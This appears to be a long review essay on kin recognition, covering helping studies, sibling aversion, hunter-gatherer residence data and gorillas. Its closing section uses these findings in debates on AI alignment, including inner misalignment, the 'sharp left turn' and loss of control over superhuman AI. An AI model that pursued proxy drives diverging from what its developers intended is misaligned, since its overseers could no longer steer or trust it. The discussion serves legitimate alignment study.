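Students offered relatives slightly more help than friends every time, but the difference was never significant. Only 16 to 22 students described each kind of person, so the studies could easily have missed a moderate preference for relatives. In the second study, students felt marginally less oneness with relatives than with friends but offered them about one point more help. That is most of the difference between the scores for taking in orphans until someone finds them a home (8.0) and raising them oneself (9.2).

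In Cialdini and colleagues' model of the third study, oneness, empathic concern, distress and sadness also left part of the effect of the relationship unexplained. The researchers accept that friendship affects help for reasons other than genetic likeness. Their statistics can't establish how the feelings affect each other, and they note that the model fits almost equally well whether oneness leads to empathic concern or the reverse. Students also rated their empathic concern after choosing how much to help, so the choice could have influenced the ratings. A model in which the feelings followed from the decision to help fitted significantly worse, but that is weaker evidence than measuring the feelings first.

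Batson et al. (1997), in *Is Empathy-Induced Helping Due to Self-Other Merging?*, tried to change people's empathy instead of only measuring it. In two experiments, participants heard about a young woman in need. The researchers told half to remain objective and half to imagine her feelings. They concluded that empathy increased helping and that a sense of overlap between self and other didn't explain the increase. Cialdini's group replied in *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping?* that Batson et al. hadn't measured the alternatives to altruism properly. From new data and reanalyses, they argued that this overlap explains help that demands a lot from the helper, and that empathy by itself produces superficial help at best.

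The philosopher Joshua May argues that merging fails as an explanation on conceptual grounds, regardless of the experimental results. Cialdini and colleagues' description of merging makes this plausible. They say that people don't confuse their bodies or circumstances with another person's, so a student who feels at one with an evicted friend still knows that her friend is the one who has lost a home. If she wants her friend to have somewhere to sleep, it isn't clear why seeing something of herself in the friend makes that wish self-interested.

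Maner and Gaillaiot (2006), in *Altruism and egoism prosocial motivations for helping depend on relationship context*, found signs that empathic concern is more strongly linked to helping relatives than to helping strangers. If so, a single rule linking feelings to help for all recipients would be too simple.

### The kinship premium

The most direct test of the relatedness account compares help to relatives and friends who are equally close. In *Altruism in social networks*, Curry, Roberts and Dunbar (2013) asked 111 people how close they felt to 12 family members and friends at different distances in their social networks, and how willing they would be to help each one. Participants were more willing to help relatives than friends, even after the researchers controlled for closeness, a difference the paper calls a "kinship premium". The researchers expected this difference because people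 can gain from helping relatives through shared genes as well as through the returned favours that friends also provide.

In *Closeness is Enough for Friends, but Not Mates or Kin* (2015), Hackman and colleagues measured how much money people would hypothetically give up to benefit someone else, in a task with a $75 reward. They tested 284 people in the United States and 63 in India, where some researchers think people understand relationships differently. Closeness explained most, and often all, of the extra money people would give up for close friends. After controlling for closeness, people would still give up $9.70 more for genetic relatives (95% range $6.50 to $12.80) and $8.30 more for their partners ($4.50 to $12.10).

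The result for friends makes it less likely that imprecise ratings created the kinship premium, because such ratings would probably create a similar premium for close friends, who also get high ratings.

An estimate of relatedness can't explain the extra $8.30 for partners, who usually aren't relatives. Hackman and colleagues suggest that people use specific information about both relatedness and pair bonds in addition to closeness. But many couples share their money, so some of what a man gives his wife comes back to him, and the same could be true of students and their parents. Norms about what one owes a spouse or a sister could also produce both premiums. The kinship premium therefore shows that closeness ratings don't fully explain how much people give, but it doesn't show that an estimate of relatedness explains the rest.

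The premiums didn't differ significantly between the two countries, but the study could have missed a substantial difference. It included only 63 people in India, so an estimate from that sample alone would be uncertain by roughly $7 in either direction if their answers varied as much as the Americans'.

Pollet and colleagues studied how far people travel to stay in touch with relatives. They asked 355 people in Germany and the Netherlands to list their living relatives and say how long it took to reach each one, when they had last met, and how close they felt on a scale from 1 to 10. The analysis covered 4,867 relatives living outside the participants' homes. The table shows the results converted into the percentage of comparisons in which people travelled further to stay in touch with a parent, child or full sibling than with a more distant relative.

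| Compared with | Weekly contact | Monthly contact |
|---|---|---|
| Half-siblings, grandparents, aunts, uncles, nieces and nephews (r = 0.25) | 82% | 75% |
| First cousins, great-grandparents, great-aunts and great-uncles (r = 0.125) | 88% | 82% |
| Second cousins (r = 0.03) | 92% | 89% |

When Pollet and colleagues controlled for closeness, the differences among the more distant relatives mostly disappeared. Monthly contact still differed between relatives with a relatedness of 0.25 and those with 0.125, although the researchers overlook this in their discussion. People also still travelled further for parents, children and siblings than for anyone else. Pollet and colleagues suggest that living together for years, or seeing one's mother care for a newborn, may affect how people treat their closest relatives in ways that don't apply to cousins.

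That would fit the relatedness account, in which strong cues raise the index for a few people, but duty to parents could produce the same pattern. The survey also didn't record who usually made the journey, so a son whose mother drove three hours every week to see him at university would appear willing to travel three hours for her.

*Biologically Costly Altruism Depends on Emotional Closeness* (Bressan, Colarelli and Cavalieri, 2009) compared low-, medium- and high-cost help among full, half and step-siblings. Costly help depended on closeness among step-siblings but not among half or full siblings. This is evidence against both the closeness account and the combined account, since under either, closeness should affect costly help to any sibling. The evidence would be weaker if nearly all the half and full siblings felt close, because closeness would then vary too little to show an effect.

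### Siblings and spouses

Sexual aversion provides a different test. A woman may feel equally close to her brother and her husband, yet be repelled only by the thought of sex with her brother. Closeness alone therefore can't determine her sexual response. Something else must distinguish the two men, and the kinship index is an obvious candidate.

The first premise is reasonable. *Principles of Relationship Differentiation*, which studied 455 young adults and 171 middle-aged couples, found that people felt close to both relatives and partners, but that reciprocity, the balance of giving and receiving, was higher with partners.

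In *Passion and compassion*, Park and Ackerman propose that familiarity leads people both to help their relatives and to feel averse to sex with them. By familiarity they mean the closeness typical of family members, not simply knowing someone. Their example is the American sitcom *Friends*, in which Joey and Rachel try to become lovers after years of friendship and find that it feels wrong. Chandler and Monica, two friends in the same group, had already become lovers successfully, and Joey's explanation is that they hadn't been such good friends. That explanation can't apply to couples who feel closer to each other than to anyone else and still want sex.

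Park and Ackerman could reply that closeness to a brother is a different kind of closeness. Unless they can identify that kind without mentioning family, they concede that the distinction between family and others produces the aversion. They could also say that closeness causes aversion only if it develops in childhood. This reply is better, and close to Westermarck's view, but it means that the timing of the contact matters as well as the feeling. A third reply is that closeness reduces desire in everyone, but attraction between partners is usually strong enough to outweigh it. This would predict that partners who grow closer want each other less, which researchers could test by following couples over time.

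Ackerman and colleagues' experiment offers limited support for an effect of closeness. They asked 241 heterosexual students to imagine sex with an opposite-sex sibling, a close friend or a stranger of similar age. The students rated how strongly they felt disgust and positive feelings, such as excitement and romantic love, on eight-point scales.

| Imagined partner | Disgust, women | Disgust, men | Positive feelings, women | Positive feelings, men |
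|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling | 6.88 | 6.90 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Close friend | 3.09 | 1.73 | 2.52 | 4.29 |
| Stranger | 1.77 | 1.00 | 4.26 | 5.04 |

Women found sex with a friend more disgusting than sex with a stranger, but the difference was only about a quarter of that between a sibling and a stranger. For men, the difference between friend and stranger wasn't significant. The friend had to be someone the student had never been romantically involved with, which would tend to exclude the friends they found most attractive. This could make friendship seem to cause an aversion when the students simply weren't attracted to the friends who remained.

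Ackerman and colleagues considered another explanation, that men often make friends with women because they hope for sex. Their second experiment therefore used a task unrelated to mating to test whether women treat friends as kin. In it, 244 students took a test alongside a stranger, a friend or a relative, and were told that the pair had done very well. Women gave friends as much credit as they gave relatives, while men gave friends as little as they gave strangers. Women may have treated their friends as kin, but they may also have been generous to anyone they felt close to. Only the sexual responses distinguish these explanations, and in those responses women clearly didn't treat friends as siblings.

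The argument from opposite sexual responses therefore refutes the claim that closeness alone governs both helping and sexual aversion. It is weaker against closeness as an explanation of helping, because people might help those they feel close to and avoid sex with those they grew up with, without a single estimate of kinship behind both. The argument is also consistent with the combined account, in which the kinship index produces aversion directly and helping through closeness, because a husband can become close in other ways without raising the index.

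Siblings who dislike each other would be a useful further test. If aversion depends on the kinship index and help depends on closeness, a brother and sister who grew up together but no longer get on should help each other little and still be repelled by the thought of sex with each other. Almost all the students in Ackerman's study were disgusted by the idea of sex with a sibling, although presumably not all of them were close to theirs. But they imagined someone described only as a sibling, so the word alone may have been enough to disgust them. A better study would have participants answer questions about a particular brother or sister, measure closeness separately from years lived together, and record facial disgust, as the Belgian study of women and their brothers did.

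## How well the cues tracked kinship among hunter-gatherers

Lieberman and colleagues assume in their model that a mother's care of a newborn (MPA) and years lived together were both correlated with relatedness among our ancestors, who lived by hunting and gathering for about 95% of our species' history. Anthropologists can't observe those ancestors, so they use the foragers of the past century or so as a guide.

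All mammal mothers nurse their young, so seeing one's mother care for a newborn (maternal perinatal association, or MPA) would have pointed to a sibling in almost any kind of group. But years lived together are evidence of kinship only if people lived longer with their relatives than with others.

### Who lives in a camp

In 2011 Kim Hill, Robert Walker and colleagues published a survey of who lives with whom in 32 foraging societies, based on records of about 5,000 people. According to the news story *New View Of How Humans Moved Away From Ape*, parents, children and siblings made up less than 10% of a typical band. The rest were more distant relatives, in-laws and people with no tie by blood or marriage. SMU's *Anthropologists link human uniqueness to hunter-gatherer group structure* reports that men and women were equally likely to stay with their families or to leave, so adult brothers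 and sisters often lived in the same band.

These findings have different implications for avoiding incest and for helping relatives. In most other primates, either the males or the females leave at puberty, which separates brothers from sisters. Human siblings who stayed together as adults could have had children together, so a sexual aversion to each other would have been useful. But if most people in the camp weren't close relatives, a person who treated everyone as kin would have wasted a lot of help.

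Dyble, Salali and colleagues (2015), in *Sex equality can explain the unique social structure of hunter-gatherer bands*, asked how people who prefer to live with relatives end up among so many non-relatives. In their computer model, everyone tries to live with as many relatives as possible. If only men choose, a camp fills with fathers, sons and brothers, plus their wives. If women have an equal say, a man may live with his wife's brother, that brother's wife, her sister and her sister's husband. The man is not genetically related to the last two.

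*Gender Equality in Hunter-Gatherer Groups* (Keener 2015) reports that in simulated camps of 20 people, 12% of pairs were unrelated when both sexes chose where to live, and 0.6% when only men did. In real camps, the figure was 11.2% among the Agta of the Philippines and 28.6% among the BaYaka of the Republic of Congo, compared with 4.2% in a Philippine farming population where men have more say. When both sexes choose, the model fits the Agta closely, but the share among the BaYaka was more than twice what it predicts. Hill called the work useful but was reluctant to accept it as the only explanation.

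"Unrelated" here apparently means having no tie by blood or marriage. *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups*, a 2021 follow-up by Dyble, Migliano and colleagues, reports that only 23.9% of the adult pairs in the 2015 Agta data were genetic relatives. If 11.2% had no tie at all, about 65% were connected only by marriage.

The 2021 study covered 615 people in 15 Agta camps. Adults had an average relatedness of 0.074 to the other adults in their camp, less than that of first cousins (0.125). Estimates for the Hadza of Tanzania (0.075) and for 34 foraging populations together (0.080) are similar. Agta adults had an average relatedness of only 0.010 to the population as a whole, so living in the same camp was some indication of kinship.

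### From the camp to the hearth

These averages describe adults, but people learn who their siblings are as children. Agta children had an average relatedness of 0.117 to the other children in their camp. Full siblings could therefore make up at most 23% of those other children (0.117 ÷ 0.5), and the true share must be lower because some of the others were cousins.

Small children spend much of their time near non-relatives. In *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks*, Chaudhary, Page and colleagues (2024) gave everyone in nine Agta and BaYaka camps a wearable sensor that recorded every two minutes who was within three metres. For the 49 children under four, siblings and unrelated campmates as a group were among the most frequent companions, partly because a child often had more than 20 unrelated campmates. The study counted relatives more distant than first cousins as unrelated.

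Chaudhary and colleagues left out signals from between 8 pm and 5 am to avoid recording who slept in the same shelter. That suited a study of childcare, but living together should distinguish siblings from other children best at night. Daytime company alone would have been a worse cue to kinship than shared meals and sleeping places.

Bayes' rule gives an estimate of how much sharing a hearth could add as a cue to kinship. The 15 Agta camps had 344 children, or about 23 each, so a typical girl has 22 other children in her camp. If three of them are her full siblings, the other 19 must be related to her by about 0.06 on average to match the published average relatedness of 0.117.

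Dyble and colleagues don't report which children shared a hearth, so this example assumes that 95% of siblings share the girl's hearth, as do 3% of the other children, such as orphaned cousins. On average, 2.85 siblings and 0.57 other children then eat with her, so the chance that a child at her hearth is a sibling is 2.85 ÷ 3.42, or 83%. The last column of the table shows how many times larger than the cost a benefit must be before Hamilton's rule favours helping.

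| What the girl knows about the other child | Chance of a full sibling | Expected relatedness | Benefit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in her camp | 14% | 0.12 | 8.5 times the cost |
| Lives in her camp, but at another hearth | 0.8% | 0.06 | 17 times |
| Shares her hearth | 83% | 0.43 | 2.3 times |
| Shares her hearth, if 10% of non-siblings do | 60% | 0.32 | 3.1 times |

A shared hearth therefore turns a poor cue into a good one, even if the hearth sometimes includes other children. The last row shows that how good the cue is depends heavily on how often families take in children who aren't theirs.

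Time spent living together could improve the cue even without the hearth, because families move. Dyble and colleagues measured how much of a camp's membership stayed the same between their visits, on a scale from 0 (everyone had changed) to 1 (nobody had). Eleven camps averaged 0.51 and ranged from 0.12 to 0.79. We can simplify by treating these figures as the chance that another child is still with the girl a year later, and assuming that her siblings always stay with her.

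At 0.51, fewer than one of the 19 other children would have been with her continuously for five years, so siblings would make up about 82% of the children who had lived with her all that time. In the most stable camp, siblings would make up only 34% after five years, and it would take about 14 years to reach 81%. Years together are therefore a much better cue to kinship in camps that break up often. These figures can't confirm the 14 to 18 years in the 2007 results, because the visits weren't necessarily a year apart and families that separate often meet again.

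Families that stay together may also be related to each other. The Agta share most small items of food within clusters of closely related households, so a child seen every day at a neighbouring hearth is more likely to be a cousin than a child from across the camp. Lieberman and colleagues expect years together to produce weaker feelings of kinship towards more distant relatives.

The age range in their model also fits these societies reasonably well. Among the Agta and BaYaka, people rarely set up a household with a spouse before 17, and nobody under 17 in Chaudhary's sample was a parent. Siblings could therefore live together for most of the period the model covers.

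### When a mother's care misleads

An older child usually has many chances to see its mother care for a baby. Forager mothers give birth about every three and a half years on average, so the next-oldest child is typically three or four when a baby arrives. Chaudhary and colleagues saw Agta and BaYaka children of about this age begin to look after a new sibling.

A mother's care of a newborn would be a misleading cue for a child whose mother nursed other women's babies. The anthropologists Barry Hewlett and Steve Winn concluded in 2014 that women in many cultures sometimes do this, but that it is normal practice in few of them. The nurse is often a relative of the baby, especially a grandmother. Relatives on the mother's side often live nearby. In Chaudhary's study, nine Agta children lived in the same camp as their mother's mother, and three lived in the same camp as their father's mother.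 Among the BaYaka children, the numbers were 11 and three.

Someone who assumes that a baby her mother is nursing is her sibling may therefore be wrong, but the baby will often be a cousin, niece or nephew. Occasional nursing also differs from the cue that Lieberman and colleagues describe, a lasting association between mother and baby that begins around birth. A child who saw her mother nurse her aunt's baby twice a week would also see the baby go home with her aunt.

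It can be hard for an older child to tell an adopted baby from a sibling, because an adoptive mother may also care for the baby day and night. If one in 20 of the babies a mother raises from birth is her dead sister's child, and the rest are her own by the older child's father, the older child's expected relatedness to a baby she raises is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.125, or 0.48, rather than 0.5. Adoption would have to be very common before a mother's care of a newborn stopped being a useful cue to kinship.

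Death and divorce probably did more to make years of living together an unreliable cue. Hewlett writes, in an introduction to studies of step-parenting and adoption among foragers, that children in these societies seldom stay with both natal parents throughout childhood. If a mother dies and her children go to different relatives, they may grow up apart from each other and alongside cousins. A boy who lived with a cousin from age 4 to 16 would have strong evidence that she was his sister. He would help her more than Hamilton's rule favours, but avoiding her as a mate would reduce his fitness only slightly.

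Separation can also prevent an older child from seeing their mother care for a newborn. One girl in Chaudhary's study lived with her grandparents because her parents had moved to a city for work. If they had another baby there, she would have to rely on any years she and the baby later spent together to recognise the baby as a sibling.

### Full and half-siblings

Seeing one's mother care for a newborn (maternal perinatal association, or MPA) doesn't distinguish full siblings from maternal half-siblings, so how closely it tracked relatedness depended on how often women had children by more than one man.

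Gyuris and colleagues suggest that prehistoric couples usually stayed together only until they had weaned a child, so people would have had three or four maternal half-siblings each. This would require almost all of a mother's children to have different fathers. But in their own examples, only 18% of children aged 11 to 15 among the Aka of central Africa live with their mother and a stepfather, and 12.5% do so among the Yora of Peru. These figures leave out children whose mother died or didn't remarry, but they suggest that many forager siblings share both parents. If 30% of the younger siblings a child saw its mother nurse were half-siblings, its expected relatedness to them would be 0.425.

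Affairs could lower relatedness further. In 2019 Maarten Larmuseau and colleagues compared the Y chromosomes of men in Belgium and the Netherlands who, according to written records, shared a male-line ancestor. They estimated that over the past 500 years about 1% of births had a father other than the recorded one. The rate was about 0.5% among farmers and about 6% among the urban poor of the nineteenth century.

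The Himba, who herd cattle in Namibia, are very different. Brooke Scelza and colleagues reported in 2020 that 48% of children born to married couples had a biological father other than the husband, and that 70% of couples had at least one such child. Husbands and wives were usually right about which children these were. Affairs can therefore produce many children without many husbands being mistaken about paternity, though the children themselves may not know whether the husband is their biological father.

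If each child of a couple has the same chance p of being fathered by another man, and no two of these children share a father, the expected relatedness of two siblings is 0.25 + 0.25 × (1 − p)². This is 0.495 at a rate of 1%, and 0.46 at 9%, the highest rate in the range for foragers cited by Lieberman and colleagues' later collaborators. At the Himba rate it is 0.32, or 0.38 if one other man fathered all of these children. Even then, the people identified as siblings by MPA would on average be more closely related than half-siblings.

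Confusing half-siblings with full siblings matters more when deciding how much to help them than when avoiding them as mates. A child of two half-siblings would still be twice as inbred as a child of first cousins, so sexual aversion to both kinds of sibling would have been worthwhile.

Both cues usually miss paternal half-siblings. The few BaYaka men with two wives, for example, divide their time between the wives, who live in different camps.

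People can learn about such relatives from others, but this may not lead to much help. *Family ties* (Koster, 2018) studied 279 people in a Nicaraguan farming community where people usually acknowledge children from affairs openly and give them their father's surname. Koster interviewed the adults about who supported them and found that closely related households were less likely to help each other if they were related partly through an affair. This may be because the children had grown up apart and didn't feel like kin, or because the man's wife discouraged contact with the other household. The result therefore can't show how much being told about relatives affects people's feelings towards them.

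### Mountain gorillas

For comparison, gorillas that live together may be closely related in one group and less so in another. Mountain gorillas of both sexes may stay in the group where they were born, so full siblings, half-siblings and unrelated animals often grow up together. Grebe, Hirwa and colleagues (2022), in *Mountain gorillas maintain strong affiliative biases for maternal siblings*, analysed nearly 40,000 hours of observations of 157 gorillas in Rwanda over 14 years.

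Gorillas that were full siblings or maternal half-siblings played with and groomed each other more than paternal half-siblings, who did so no more than unrelated animals. This held after the researchers allowed for how often the mothers were nearby, and among pairs that had lived in the same group since the younger one's first year. Living in the same group therefore wasn't enough to make gorillas treat each other as siblings. Association with the same mother, such as sharing her night nest, could explain the difference, but the researchers had no measure of this.

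Males and females did, however, fight less if they were siblings of any kind, including paternal half-siblings. This might mean that they recognised their siblings, but familiarity could also account for it. The difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant among pairs that had lived together since the younger one's first year, and much of the aggression occurred when females joined a new group and met unfamiliar males.

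Grebe and colleagues suggest that gorilla groups once had a single breeding male. Any two young gorillas in a group would then have been at least paternal half-siblings, so living together would have been enough to identify kin. Many groups now have several breeding males, and living together no longer separates paternal siblings from others. This is an inference about the past, and only ten of the pairs in the study came from groups with one male. Even so, a cue's value can't be judged from a species' present groups alone. If human groups also changed, years of living together could be a better or worse cue to kinship in recent camps than it was when the response to it evolved.

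### How far recent foragers resemble ancestral ones

Farmers and herders took over much of the best land, so recent foragers may live in unusually poor places, which could have made their groups smaller and more mobile than earlier ones. *Living with Kin in Lowland Horticultural Societies* (Walker, Beckerman and colleagues, 2013) partly addresses this problem by examining 34 societies in Central and South America that grow crops but also hunt, fish and gather. These societies tend to have larger, more settled groups on better land. Adult brothers and sisters often lived together there too, although women lived with more close relatives than forager women do. The censuses combined full and half-siblings and relied on reported paternity, so they can't show how common each kind was.

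Dyble and colleagues add that recent foragers trade with farmers and live under modern states, and that anthropologists have mostly studied mobile groups that don't store food. Some past foragers settled beside rich fishing grounds and lived in larger, less equal communities. Among the Agta, larger camps had lower average relatedness (a correlation of −0.68), so those settled communities probably contained a smaller share of kin. Their members would also have moved less often, so two unrelated children might have lived in the same settlement for 14 years. Time spent in the same settlement would then have been a poor cue to kinship, and time spent sharing a hearth would have been a better one.

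DNA from ancient remains can test some of these guesses. At Sunghir in Russia, Martin Sikora and colleagues (2017) sequenced the genomes of four people buried about 34,000 years ago, including two boys laid head to head in one grave. None of the four were close relatives, and none had parents who were closely related to each other. This fits with people finding mates outside a small circle of kin, but four burials don't show everyone who lived in a camp.

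In 2022 Laurits Skov and colleagues identified a father and his teenage daughter among the remains of 11 Neanderthals from Chagyrskaya Cave in Siberia. The group's maternally inherited DNA was much more varied than the men's Y chromosomes, which suggests that women often moved to their partners' groups. If early humans did the same, many of the children in a camp would have been cousins whose fathers were brothers. Children would then have spent years living alongside cousins as well as siblings, and to tell them apart they would still have needed to notice who shared their hearth or whom their mother cared for.

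## Kin recognition in arguments about AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters so that its outputs earn a better score. Some writers on alignment compare this with natural selection, which favoured gene variants that left more copies of themselves. They ask whether humans, the most intelligent product of selection, want to leave more copies of their genes.

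Most of these writers discuss evolution in general, usually with sweet food and contraception as examples. Kin recognition comes up only occasionally, but it is a useful case because Hamilton's rule specifies what selection favoured and there is evidence of which cues people respond to instead.

### Evolved drives in a new environment

*Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (Yudkowsky, 2007) starts from a remark by John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two of the three researchers behind the kinship index. They wrote that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors reproduce, and organisms act on it whether or not it still helps.

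Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay uses taste as its main example and doesn't discuss kin cues. Fifty thousand years ago, a liking for sugar and fat led people to scarce calories. The same liking now leads them to ice cream, which has more sugar, fat and salt than any ancestral food. Yudkowsky compares taste buds to a screwdriver, which doesn't change shape when someone tries it on the wrong screw, because its purpose exists only in its designer's mind.

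In *Thou Art Godshatter*, another essay, Yudkowsky imagines agents who care only about spreading their genes. They would never use birth control, and grandmothers would look after their grandchildren but kill themselves once they became a net drain on resources. One could add that such agents would want a DNA test before deciding how much to help a brother.

Kin recognition supports Yudkowsky's point better than ice cream does in one respect, because knowing the truth doesn't seem to switch off the response. The Taiwanese couples who grew up together had fewer children than couples who met later, even though most of them must have known that they weren't siblings. Ice cream doesn't show this as well, because few people consider whether eating it will help to spread their genes.

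Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the comparison with evolution in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hiscott (2025), in *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, reports its conclusion that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. According to a critical review, *Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"*, the book argues that evolution pushed humans to have many children, but that they moved further from this as intelligence gave them more options. The reviewer adds that a man could best spread his genes by donating to sperm banks, but few men do. By analogy, an AI may acquire drives that earn good scores in training but lead to different behaviour once it has new options.

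Soares (2022) distinguishes two claims in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. The first, which Soares hopes is uncontroversial, is that people regularly trade the spread of their genes against other things they value. The second is that if an AI valued goodness only in the way humans value spreading their genes, the future would not be particularly good.

The evidence on kin supports the first claim but complicates the second. Care for siblings is one of the human drives closest to what selection favoured, and it is often strong. An AI that cared about people as dependably as most people care about their siblings might be fairly safe. But if its care depended on a cue, it could neglect people without it, as people often neglect paternal half-siblings who grew up elsewhere.

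### What the genome can point to

Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that selection probably couldn't have given people a drive to help whomever they believe to be their relatives, though such a drive might have worked better. Developers who want an AI to value trees face a similar problem. The AI will form a concept of a tree during training, but they can't write a program beforehand that finds this concept, because nobody knows which parts of the network will encode it.

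People learn concepts such as death and family during their lives, and these concepts probably don't form at predictable places in the brain. Turner concludes that the genome can't specify a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about their family. It can specify a circuit that responds to cute faces, because signals from the eyes arrive along predictable paths.

Turner considers whether the genome could locate concepts because they always form in the same position relative to the brain's visual areas. But the brains of people born blind develop very differently, so a circuit wired to the usual position would miss their concept of a person, and blind people still care about others. Turner first put the chance that the genome reaches several such concepts at under 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation, and later lowered it to 3%.

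If Turner is right, human values grow out of fairly simple innate circuits and a great deal of learning, and developers might be able to shape an AI's values in a similar way. One commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of this approach, guessed that it would take thousands of lines of code to describe the innate reward circuits, and millions or billions to describe an adult's desires.

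The sibling cues fit Turner's argument because they depend on things a child can see and hear. To use years of living together as a cue, a brain only has to recognise a person and track how long that person has been around. Using the sight of one's mother caring for a newborn (MPA) is more demanding, because the child must pick out its own mother and notice whose baby she is feeding. The genome might set this up in steps, for instance by having the child learn its mother's smell and voice early and then respond when she is often close to something that looks and cries like a baby. If the 2007 model is right, the brain also has a rule for combining the two cues. This system needs more innate machinery than a detector for cute faces, but it doesn't require the genome to locate the concept of a sibling.

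The most direct use of kin cues came in the discussion of Turner's essay, where one commenter argued that the genome does solve the problem, through "proxy matching". In proxy matching, a simple innate circuit detects something that usually goes with the target, and the brain learns a more exact concept from the examples the circuit picks out. The commenter described the Westermarck effect as a circuit that disables attraction to the people most familiar in childhood, and noted that it fails for relatives who grew up apart.

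The commenter also suggested that the brain estimates kinship from how much of its capacity it devotes to modelling a person, which depends on familiarity. Familiarity might explain the cue from living together, but it doesn't seem to explain MPA, because people with MPA in the sibling studies were very willing to help however long they had lived with the sibling.

### How a circuit could find the right people

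Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has worked on the same problem for several years. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how he divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, learns from experience, a bit like an AI's neural network. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives and reactions.

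Byrnes (2022), in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, uses the term "symbol grounding problem" for the difficulty of linking the steering subsystem to the learning subsystem. The learning subsystem holds a huge number of unlabelled patterns, and the steering subsystem must somehow react to the right ones. Byrnes illustrates a possible solution with goslings, which follow whatever suitable object they see between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. In this sketch, a crude innate detector signals that something like a mother is in view, and a learning circuit stores what she looks like. The learning then stops permanently, and the stored appearance makes the gosling want to stay near her. Because the detector is crude, goslings will follow a boot or a box if their mother isn't there.

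In a reply to a reader, Byrnes wrote that the Westermarck effect might work in a similar way, but not necessarily. For siblings, the crude detector might respond to a small child who is always around at mealtimes and at night, and the circuit would learn to attach the aversion to that child. If learning stopped early, as it does in goslings, the circuit would have a sensitive period like the one Arthur Wolf proposed. If learning continued, it would fit the 2007 model, in which years of living together count until about age 18.

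Byrnes's later work is mainly about compassion and status. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) proposes that innate detectors for faces, voices and other signs of people trigger a signal that one is thinking of another person. Learning then extends this signal to people who aren't present. A 2026 paper version with the same title still calls the account a sketch. Byrnes thinks an explanation of these instincts would be useful because someone may build an AI that learns as the brain does, and its developers would want it to care about people for their own sake.

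*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes false positives and false negatives in sympathy: people may feel sorry for a teddy bear and be indifferent to the suffering of slaves. Sympathy is unpleasant when others suffer, so people have a reason to look away or to persuade themselves that the sufferer doesn't count. Kin cues are harder to evade, because an adult can't change who they grew up with. An AI's care for people might likewise be safer if it depended on cues that the AI couldn't alter or ignore.

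In Byrnes's account, sympathy depends on whether the brain classes someone as a friend or an enemy, and kinship has no special role. Byrnes suspects that love and lust have separate circuits. If so, the brain would need to give both circuits information about kinship, as Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides propose, or each would need its own cues. *Neuroscience of human sexual attraction triggers*, also from 2025, doesn't discuss kin, but says that the brain's solutions to such problems "only sorta work" and have side effects. The aversion between unrelated children who grow up together would be one such side effect.

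### Whether the comparison holds

Soares predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly improve and its good behaviour fails to keep up, and used human evolution as the central analogy. Pope (2023) objects in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that evolution and AI training work too differently for the analogy to hold. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but this learning is lost when they die, and selection only slightly changes the mix of traits in the next generation. A girl on a kibbutz could learn that the boys in her group weren't her brothers, but she could not pass this knowledge on through her genes. Training, by contrast, directly changes the network that does the learning.

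According to a summary of Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, another important difference between human evolution and AI training is that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't reward them for pursuing it. AI systems do encounter human values throughout their training, so developers have a concept to aim at.

Kin recognition is a harder case for this argument than genetic fitness, because people have a concept of a brother or sister, and early humans may have had one too. Selection still seems to have relied on cues, perhaps because the genome had no access to the concept or because what others said about kinship was unreliable. A learner that has a concept may therefore not come to care about it unless the training process can also connect the concept to the reward.

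However, people's moral judgements of incest depended mainly on actual kinship rather than on a shared home. Once people had a concept of siblings, they could base a rule on it, which gives some support to Pope's optimism, although the rule may not come from an evolved drive.

Other critics doubt that evolution failed at all. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment*, argues that human intelligence enormously increased the number of human gene copies, the only measure of success that matters for evolution. If intelligent species commonly turned against their genes' interests, Cannell would expect to find traces of extinct ones, such as the remains of intelligent dinosaurs or the ruins of elephant cities.

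Kin cues offer some support for this view, because they still work in most modern families. Cofnas describes the people we grow up with as "almost always our biological siblings". Mothers in cities usually raise their own babies, and brothers and sisters usually live together, much as they did in foraging camps. Sweetness became a poor guide to good food partly because companies compete to make food that people can't resist, while few people gain from making strangers seem like siblings. Recognition can fail badly when others do gain from deceiving it, as it does in birds that raise cuckoos. Cannell's evidence about numbers also can't show that a drive will keep working if circumstances change further, and Yudkowsky and Soares worry that it won't.

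*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* argues that fitness is not evolution's goal. One reply accepts that calling it the "objective" is sloppy, but still finds selection a reasonable analogy for inner misalignment, in which a trained system pursues something other than what its training rewarded. The argument from sibling recognition doesn't depend on evolution having a goal. Gene variants spread because their carriers helped close relatives, but the carriers ended up responding to people they had lived with.

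The dispute also affects how an AI should learn what people value. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025) proposes using evolutionary psychology to define human values for AI systems. Kinship would be a hard case, because a woman may love an adopted brother as much as a biological one, and an AI that traced her love to a mechanism for helping genetic relatives could wrongly treat it as a mistake.

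### What developers can do that selection could not

A commenter on *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* points out that programmers can write whatever reward function they like, but adds that the comparison with the genome still partly holds if programmers can't fully interpret the AI's thoughts, which the commenter thinks likely. Turner notes that developers, unlike evolution, can plan, but they may get very few attempts with a highly capable AI, whereas evolution could try many variants.

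Developers can also give a model the labels that a child lacks, by marking each training example as a sibling or a non-sibling. If the model treats everyone in a household as siblings, developers can add examples of lodgers, adopted children and half-siblings who live elsewhere, and train it further. Natural selection could correct such an error in people only if the error reduced their number of surviving children enough over many generations.

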